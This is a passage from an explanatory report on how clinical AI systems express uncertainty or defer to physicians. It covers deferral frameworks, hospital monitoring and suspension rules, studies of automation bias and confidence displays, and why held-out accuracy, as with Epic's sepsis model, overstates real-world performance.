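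The second rule treats a case as "complete" when the model has all the inputs it was built to use, but a test outside those inputs might still separate patients who will recover from those who won't. A system that advised against further tests whenever its inputs were complete would sometimes stop a physician from ordering a test that mattered. The rules also set no deadlines and no default for unanswered alerts, so a hospital would have to add both. Zikos and colleagues state that they have no empirical validation, and they propose a simulation on past records followed by a study with clinicians. They say that a failure to reduce inappropriate testing or breaches of protocol would count against the rules.

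BODHI is a "humble AI" framework for language models from a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, one module has the model estimate its own certainty. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause, ask for a specific test or part of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist.

A grid of four responses determines how cautious the system should be, but descriptions of it differ. *Beyond overconfidence* bases the grid on the complexity of the case and the severity of the possible harm, so a simple but life-threatening case goes to a human even if the model is confident. The caption on the project's website, MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, instead gives the dimensions as complexity and the model's confidence. A hospital would need to know which version it was adopting.

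*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) tested the BODHI framework with two older OpenAI models on 200 written cases. With the framework, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's responses that included appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, and its overall quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, the share with clarifying questions rose from 0 to 73.5%, but the overall score rose by only 2.2 points, so asking many more questions did not always make the answers much better. A system that asks a question in 97% of cases may also ask unnecessary ones, which would cause noticeable delays on a busy ward. Maximin Lange, one of the framework's developers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) in July that tests with real clinicians were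 the next step. The team has begun introducing BODHI to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

Van Daalen and colleagues propose a simpler traffic light for cancer care, whose colour depends only on how much a patient differs from the patients in the training data. When uncertainty is high, the physician should treat the case like any other difficult one and seek a second opinion, order a further test such as a biopsy, or, if the disease grows slowly, wait and see. They recommend that each clinic adjust the cut-offs to the disease and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, and they warn against a universal "magic cutoff". For example, a fixed value on PET scans could lead to misdiagnosis because readings vary with the scanner and the patient.

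The article applies the system to one patient, a 67-year-old man whose scan for prostate cancer happened to show a mass near the heart. The thymus model gave a 10% probability that the mass was a high-risk tumour, and the light was amber. His doctors treated the prostate cancer and decided to watch the mass, partly because of his age. The article doesn't report what happened to him afterward, and one case cannot show whether the amber light improved the decision.

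His light was amber because his distance from the nearest low-risk training patient was between the median and the 75th percentile for that group. With cut-offs like these, about a quarter of patients who closely resemble the training group will get a red light and another quarter an amber one. That is manageable for a rare tumour the hospital sees about nine times a year. In a service with 200 patients a day, it would mean 50 red lights a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at 20 minutes each.

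| Framework | What determines the action | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-AI | Cause of the uncertainty, severity of harm, hospital protocols | One invented patient |
| BODHI ("humble AI") | Complexity of the case, and either severity of harm or the model's confidence | 200 written cases with two language models |
| Traffic light | Distance from the training patients | One small model and one real patient |
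| Three requirements in *The Clinician's Veto* | Calibrated confidence and the type of uncertainty | Survey of 136 prescribers |

No trial has yet measured whether any of the four improves physicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. Their advice on missing data and unfamiliar patients is sensible and matches what careful physicians already do. But their effect on a ward is unknown, so a hospital that adopts one should treat the first months as a test.

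### Rules for use over time

A protocol that suits a model may stop suiting it within months, because patients, laboratory methods and the software change. CancerConnect, summarizing an article by Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (May 2026), suggests that health systems track how often an AI system expresses uncertainty and compare this with its accuracy and patients' outcomes. A hospital needs to watch at least the deferral rate, the override rate and calibration. The numerical limits below are examples.

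**Deferral rate.** If the model sees 200 patients a day and normally defers 10% of them, it defers about 140 a week. Chance alone will rarely take that number below about 106 or above about 174, so a number outside those limits calls for an investigation. A rise may mean that a data feed has failed or that a new kind of patient has arrived. A normal rate does not prove that the model is working, since the kidney disease models failed in Boston without becoming less certain.

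The hospital should also calculate the rate for each group of patients. Colliver and colleagues point out that persistently high uncertainty in one group may be a sign of bias, for example because the training data contained too few such patients. Monitoring uncertainty by group can reveal the problem before there are enough outcomes to count errors.

A high override rate may mean that physicians have found a fault in the model, and a rate near zero may mean that they have stopped checking it. Patient outcomes are needed to tell whether the overrides were right. Suppose that, over three months, physicians using the sample protocol gave ceftriaxone to 40 patients for whom the model favoured meropenem. If cultures later showed resistance in 12 of them (30%), the overrides did harm on average, because that rate is well above the 10% threshold. If only 2 of the 40 (5%) had resistant bacteria,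 the physicians were right, and the model overestimates the risk for patients of that kind.

**Calibration.** Suppose the model estimated a risk of about 15% for each of 500 recent patients. If the estimates are accurate, about 75 of these patients should have had resistant infections, and chance would usually keep the number between about 59 and 91. If 110 did, the real risk is about 22%, and the hospital needs to recalibrate the model before relying on its estimates. The comparison must include patients the model did not flag, which is one reason the sample protocol requires cultures from everyone. The hospital should separately count patients whose cultures grow nothing, because no one knows whether their infections were resistant.

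As Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, two organisations publish different limits for calling bacteria resistant, so bacteria close to a limit may get different labels in different laboratories. A change of standard could therefore look like a fault in the model. They also recommend measuring the effects on prescribing, such as the time until a patient gets an effective drug and how often physicians switch to a narrower one. These measures would show whether the defaults were leading physicians to prescribe too much meropenem.

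**Suspension.** The hospital should name one person on every shift who can switch the model off without waiting for a committee. Reasonable grounds are:

- a failed or altered data feed;
- a software update that the hospital hasn't checked on its own patients;
- calibration outside the agreed limits;
- an unexplained change in the deferral rate that lasts two weeks;
- serious harm to a patient in which the model's output may have played a part;
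- too few reviewers to meet the time limits.

When the model is off, physicians return to the ward's ordinary antibiotic guideline, so someone must keep that guideline current and new staff must learn to use it. Before switching the model back on, the hospital can run it for a few weeks with its output hidden from the treating physicians and compare its estimates with the culture results. The deferral rate from those weeks also shows how many reviewers the ward will need.

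## What do physicians do when a model shows doubt or declines to answer?

A protocol can set who reviews a deferred case and by when, but the patient's treatment still depends on how well that person decides. Most estimates of the effects of deferral assume that physicians told that the model has no answer will make the same decisions they would make without a model. A team led from the University of Michigan tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians and found that it does not fully hold.

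### The Michigan experiment

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025; since revised) used cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic disease that narrows the airways). A patient may have any combination of them, or none, so each patient requires three separate treatment decisions: whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, drugs that remove fluid for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

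The 45 written cases described real patients from one teaching hospital. At least four physicians had studied each patient's record, and their averaged judgement served as the right answer. A model trained on chest X-rays and hospital records scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the patient probably had it.

Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all three scores for every patient and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before they began, these 134 had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

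The researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. Of the model's 135 predictions, three for each patient, they selected 28 that were nearly all wrong. They deliberately included a few correct ones because no real system would withhold only its errors. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right. Three of each clinician's six AI cases contained at least one of the 28 selected predictions.

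The table covers only decisions about those 28 predictions. A missed treatment means a patient with the condition did not get the drug for it, and an unneeded treatment means a patient without the condition got the drug.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
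| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Unfounded diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions reduced correct treatment decisions by 12 percentage points. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The clinicians had the history, laboratory results and X-ray, and made better decisions before they saw the model's predictions. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatment the more dangerous error in respiratory failure, because delaying the right antibiotic can harm a patient more than an unnecessary dose.

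The evidence for undertreatment is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and by that measure withholding worked almost completely, with 62% of diagnoses correct compared with 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this could have been due to chance. The paper leads with the treatment results because treatments are what affect patients. That is reasonable, but it means the paper's main finding comes from a secondary measure.

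The comparison with "no AI" is also flawed because the three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have changed how clinicians handled the later ones. Only the comparison between the two AI groups was randomized. In that comparison, withholding predictions cut unneeded treatments from 55% to 41% and made no difference to missed treatments. A hospital choosing between showing bad predictions and hiding them should therefore hide them.

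Accuracy was also higher with deferrals across all the predictions. On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferrals. That gain depends on using the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do.

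### Why a deferral might sound like a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. One is that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. This fits the finding that clinicians diagnosed the deferred conditions less often than they had without AI, both in patients who had them (46% missed, up from 39%) and in patients who did not (21% wrongly diagnosed, down from 28%).

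The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician may settle on heart failure and think less about pneumonia. This could happen only because the system scored some diagnoses for a patient and not others. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, the system showed either everything or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

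Making physicians consider each deferred condition explicitly may not prevent missed treatments. The survey required clinicians to enter their own probability for all three conditions for every patient before choosing treatments, yet they still missed more treatments when the model deferred. They also rated these cases slightly harder, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI.

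The effect seemed to depend on experience with decision support tools. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used such a tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men and more often physicians, and any of these differences could explain the result. Experience was also defined loosely, since the question covered any "clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple warning about drug interactions.

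Sixty-six participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. Wrong predictions reduced their treatment accuracy by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. When these predictions were withheld, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 13 of those points and the physicians only 2. Missed treatments rose by a similar amount in both groups, so longer training did not protect against that error.

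The experiment used written cases, so wrong answers harmed nobody, and the pressure of a real ward might make clinicians more careful or more reliant on the model. The researchers chose predictions by whether they were correct, which let them study how clinicians react to a deferral separately from how good the deferral method is. A real system would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. A fault in the survey software showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, but excluding the repeats did not change the results. The researchers also excluded 13 people who finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

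Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a deferral itself gives information to the person who receives it. This also makes simulated gains from deferral less certain, as the next section explains. A hospital could test its own wording on staff. "Pneumonia not assessed" might lead to fewer misses than "the model defers to you", but the experiment did not test any alternative message.

### Showing a confidence score

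A system can also answer every time and show how confident it is. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of showing confidence with 272 participants. These were American adults recruited online, not physicians, who guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and job. Each made 40 guesses that counted towards a bonus, and the AI was right on 32 of them.

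| Help given | Average share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and the statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, with the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, with the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. They also did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 80%. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not help much, because it gave them no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

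The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI was rightly unsure about four of its eight mistakes and overconfident about the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who also saw its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases followed the wrong answer less often when the AI was rightly unsure and more often when it was overconfident. If 80% of people would follow a wrong answer shown alone, then by the study's estimates a high confidence score would raise that to about 92% and a low one would reduce it to about 71%. High accuracy on similar cases would raise it to about 88%, and low accuracy would reduce it to about 69%.

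A confidence score can therefore increase automation bias where the model is miscalibrated. Displaying one would be riskiest with models like the kidney disease models described earlier, whose single confident answers for Boston patients were usually wrong.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of this experiment to advise on the design of decision support for physicians, without running a new experiment on them. It recommends showing a system's performance on similar past cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data do not support that claim about confident errors. People who saw accuracy on similar cases followed confident mistakes more often than people who saw no such information. They followed them somewhat less often than people who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not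 significant. A confidence score also did about as well overall, so the case for showing similar-case accuracy rests mainly on the idea that it is easier to understand, which participants' own ratings did not confirm.

Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to medicine. Guessing incomes takes no training, so participants had little expertise to weigh against the AI's answer. They also learned after every guess whether they had been right, whereas a physician may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if ever.

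### More trust is not better judgement

Experiments with physicians have mostly measured trust, and the results show that this is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% without AI, then 72.3% with an AI's diagnosis, and finally 73.2% with the diagnosis plus an explanation and an indication of how certain the AI was. The diagnosis alone clearly improved accuracy, but the further gain from adding the explanation and the certainty could have been due to chance.

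The clinicians' trust in the AI rose by 17.5% when they saw its explanations and certainty, and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%. Yet they trusted the AI about equally whether it was certain or uncertain, with average scores of 6.95 and 6.96. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower when the AI was uncertain, at 7.69 compared with 7.82. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 67.9% of cases if they saw the explanations and certainty, up from 63.0% if they saw only the diagnosis, though this rise too could be due to chance.

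The clinicians saw the model's certainty and its explanation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A persuasive explanation may have made clinicians pay less attention to the warning. If so, hospitals that add explanations to uncertain predictions could make staff less likely to notice the uncertainty.

Showing physicians where an AI is unsure can raise their trust in its output. In Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on 30 spinal scans. For half of the scans, they also saw a coloured map of the areas where the AI was unsure. With the map, their average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Junior doctors' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7.

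The physicians also rated the outlines higher when they had the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the map did not improve them. The researchers had picked the scans so that a third had poor outlines. A useful warning should have lowered trust in those, but the researchers report trust by seniority and not separately for good and poor outlines. The map marked the faulty area in four of the five worst cases. However, the researchers did not measure whether the physicians corrected the outlines or planned better operations, and there was no group without AI.

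The shorter review time could mean that the physicians looked straight at the doubtful areas, or that they checked less. The difference matters because about one in ten outlines that the system rated as reliable was not. A study could tell the two apart by asking physicians to correct the outlines and comparing their versions with an expert's.

An uncertainty display works if physicians follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Average trust scores and the share of advice that physicians accept do not measure this.

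### Should the physician or the AI go first?

A hospital can show the model's output as soon as a physician opens the case, or only after the physician has recorded a diagnosis. Deciding first should protect against automation bias, because the physician forms a view before the model can influence it. But physicians may then defend that view and ignore good advice.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 German dermatologists decide first. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24. The outcomes, counted over all 5,352 decisions, were:

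| The dermatologist's first answer | The AI's answer | Decisions | Ended up correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (almost all) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (almost none) |

The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers. In 1,384 cases the AI was right and they were wrong, and they corrected their answer in one in ten of these. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%. They resisted most of the AI's mistakes, but in 82 cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which cancelled more than half of the gain from their corrections.

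The scoring makes these figures look somewhat worse than they are. A rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for any lesion. Moving from 35 to 45 on a harmless mole therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one, while a dermatologist who rated a melanoma at 35 had to move above 60 to be counted as correct. The AI's displayed confidence was also random, so it could not have helped the dermatologists judge whether the AI was right.

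Küper and colleagues did not test showing the AI's answer first. Federico Cabitza and colleagues did in 2023, with 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 readers of electrocardiograms, and found that accuracy was higher in that order. This agrees with the German result, where people who had already committed to an answer made little use of good advice. It does not show which order is better when the model is often wrong. The Michigan clinicians read each case before they saw the predictions but did not record an opinion, and wrong predictions still misled them.

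The better order therefore depends on how often the model is right about these cases compared with the physician. If the model is much more accurate, seeing its answer first helps more often than it harms. If its errors are common or hard to recognise, the physician benefits more from forming an independent opinion first. A hospital could vary the order with the model's confidence, showing confident answers at once and holding back doubtful ones until the physician has recorded a diagnosis. Physicians would know from a delayed answer that the model's confidence was low, so the hospital would need to check for the reaction the Michigan team saw.

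### Late in the shift

A warning also has no effect if the physician never opens the tool. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (October 2026), Yesil reported that emergency doctors used an AI system less the further they were into a shift. The report is based on *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*. That paper describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system built from several language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital.

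According to Yesil's summary, the study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

Each hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Doctors were more likely to open it when a case involved a radiology consultation, so they seem to have kept it for decisions where they expected it to help.

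Yesil blames fatigue, but his figures do not establish that. Doctors late in a shift may be busier, or may be finishing cases they have already thought through. The separate fall from 68% to 30% happened over weeks and could reflect the end of early curiosity. If fatigue is the cause, a system that passes its hardest cases to a doctor at the end of a night shift gives them to someone less able to deal with them. This is a guess, because the pilot measured how often doctors opened the tool, not how well they decided.

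Use of these tools does not always fall over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that clinicians at 16 Penda Health primary care clinics used in 47% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. Use rose at nearly all the clinics, and by September it exceeded 60% at seven of them. It ranged from about 41% at one clinic to 81% at another, which suggests that local habits and management matter as well as the software.

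### Does training solve the problem?

A common reply to all this is that physicians need to learn how AI fails. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model, GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

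Training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. It is unknown how much it helped, because no untrained physicians took part. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 12-point gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from being misled. The screen did not show which recommendations were doubtful, so the trial tested whether physicians could find errors unaided.

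Jabbour and colleagues propose narrower training to teach clinicians that a deferred condition still needs diagnosis and treatment. Their participants had already confirmed that they understood this, so a short explanation is not enough. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on a system more through exposure than through explanation, since the participants who guessed incomes improved without reporting a better understanding of the AI. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the same practice and feedback after each answer.

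Training can also push physicians too far towards rejecting the model. Among the German dermatologists, those with more years of practice trusted the AI slightly less, and they rejected both its mistakes and its correct advice a little more often. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience improved by about one percentage point with the AI, no more than their juniors did. A course that taught only suspicion could likewise lead physicians to reject more correct advice, so a hospital should test staff before and after it on cases where the model is right, wrong or defers.

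## Why is high accuracy on held-out data not enough?

Developers usually test a medical model on data held out from training. A good result shows that the model has learned more than the details of its training patients, but not how it will do at another hospital, whether its warnings will come early enough to help, or what physicians will do with them. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, says that most studies examine only a model's performance on fixed datasets, not its fit with daily work or its effects on patients' care.

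### The test patients resemble the training patients

If a developer sets aside every fifth patient from a hospital's records, the test patients have the same doctors, laboratory machines and mix of illnesses as the training patients. Any pattern specific to that hospital that the model has learned works equally well on both groups.

The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

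In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

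The gap came partly from the change of hospital and partly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis, while the Michigan team also used clinical criteria. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise. Later work found that the model's performance differed greatly between hospitals. It did worse where there was more sepsis and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

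In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on live data from 227,091 encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the cut-off at each system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

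| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients tested who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the first, whose AUROC at the same hospitals ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time, the outside results roughly agreed with Epic's own tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far too many alarms or far too few. All four health systems had trained the model locally, so the study can't show how it performs without local training.

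As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that training the current model locally addresses the differences between sites.

The drop at a new hospital can be much smaller than it was in Michigan. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that diagnoses ovarian cancer from routine laboratory tests. Its AUROC was 0.949 on internal data, and 0.882 and 0.884 on past patients from other hospitals. The external results are still good, but anyone planning around the internal figure would expect too much.

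### Uncertainty estimates can fail at the same time

A model's confidence score often doesn't fall for unfamiliar patients, because it comes from the same inputs and learned patterns as the prediction. When a pattern stops holding, the prediction can be wrong while the confidence score stays high. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness, since its guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the past patients used to set the cut-off.

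*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) shows that a model can rank patients well by risk and still give unreliable prediction sets for a new group of patients. The study predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity, and tested each model on a group it had not seen. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. A simple model that used the combined activity of related genes averaged 91%. Models that used individual genes fell well short, although they ranked patients about as well. When the researchers recalculated the cut-offs using outcomes from the new patients, all the models came close to 90%. A hospital can do the same only if it already has outcomes for enough of its own patients.

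Failures may also be more common among the patients who most need help. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* tested a method that predicts a set of possible severity grades for an eye disease caused by diabetes. On internal images, the sets roughly met their target for how often they should include the correct grade, but they missed it on two outside collections. In one of these, the failures were concentrated in severe disease. Requiring each set to contain only neighbouring grades improved the results for severe cases but made the sets larger.

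Hospitals also differ in which measurements they record. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes accounting for this when setting cut-offs, but warns that errors within a group of patients can still change at a new site. It also shows that a pooled figure can hide differences between hospitals, just as it can hide differences between groups of patients.

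Eniolade suggests using such failures as a warning. If a hospital sees the rate fall from 97% to 22%, as it did for one of the kidney disease models in Boston, it knows that the model doesn't suit its patients. However, the hospital can calculate the rate only after it knows the true diagnoses.

### Counting the cases that the model did not answer

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model answers 800 cases and leaves the other 200 entirely to physicians. The 800 cases include 40 of the ill patients, and the model finds 36 of them, so its developers can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%. But the other 60 ill patients are among the cases it did not answer. The model answered 84% of the healthy patients' cases and only 40% of the ill patients' cases.

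If physicians find 69% of those 60 patients, the rate for clinicians without AI in the Michigan experiment, they find about 41, and the total found is 77 of 100. If they find 58%, the rate for clinicians after a deferral, they find about 35, and the total is 71.

To see the effect on healthy patients, suppose that the model wrongly flags 38 of the 760 it answers. Suppose also that physicians wrongly treat 40% of the 140 healthy patients left to them, or 41% after a deferral, as the Michigan clinicians did. The results then depend heavily on how the developers count the 200 undecided cases:

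| Treatment of undecided cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 95% |
| Count them all as negative | 36% | 96% |
| Count them all as positive | 96% | 80% |
| Use physicians' decisions, at the rates without AI | 77% | 90% |
| Use physicians' decisions, at the rates after a deferral | 71% | 89% |

How to count undecided results depends on what the hospital does with these patients. If an undecided result produces no alarm and nobody looks at the patient, it works as a negative. If every undecided patient gets a further test, it works as a positive, and the 80% specificity correctly counts the 140 healthy people who get an unnecessary test as false positives. If a physician decides, only the physician's decisions can show how well the system works. Developers should therefore report how many ill and healthy patients got no answer, so that each hospital can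 work out the figures for its own practice.

The Epic sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient's blood count hasn't arrived, so Wong and colleagues discarded them in their test of the model. They then left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% elsewhere. This is reasonable in a study of early warning, since there was little time to warn anyone. But the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded cases count as missed, sensitivity is 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

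### A simulated team is not a real one

Researchers often estimate how a model and physicians would perform together by collecting their answers separately and then combining them, as in the tests of CoDoC. This method assumes that physicians decide as usual after the model abstains, but the Michigan experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that they may not.

In the example above, a simulation would give 77 ill patients found, but using physicians' detection rate after a deferral gives 71. Suppose that physicians working alone would find 34 of the 40 ill patients in the answered cases, which are easier, and 41 of the other 60, or 75 in total. The simulation would then make the team look slightly better than physicians alone, when in practice it would find fewer ill patients than they would.

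The effect on a ward may be smaller than in the Michigan experiment, but even a small effect could matter. If deferral caused physicians to find three fewer of the 60 patients, the team would find 74 and the benefit would be gone.

### What doctors suspected is already in the records

Hospital records show what staff did as well as how ill the patient was. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders a blood culture, measures lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and starts antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

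Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same sepsis model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each time, they removed more of the predictions made late in the stay to measure how much those predictions affected the score.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
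|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those that also came before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after a doctor had acted.

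Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no doctors' orders, only data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that the Epic model's reliance on doctors' actions explains only part of its fall.

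The second version of the sepsis model lost much less accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Its AUROC fell by about 0.02 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its inputs still include the medication that patients receive. Such an input is therefore a reason to repeat this test, but not to reject a model outright.

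Past treatment also changes the outcomes that a model learns from. In the 1990s, researchers building models to predict deaths from pneumonia found that one had learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. The prediction was correct for the patients in the records and would have been correct for held-out patients who received the same care. But a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the treatment that made them low-risk.

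### How an accurate model can cause harm

The asthma rule would have become inaccurate as soon as a hospital acted on it, so someone might have noticed the problem. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients even while its AUROC improves. The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The numbers below are invented.

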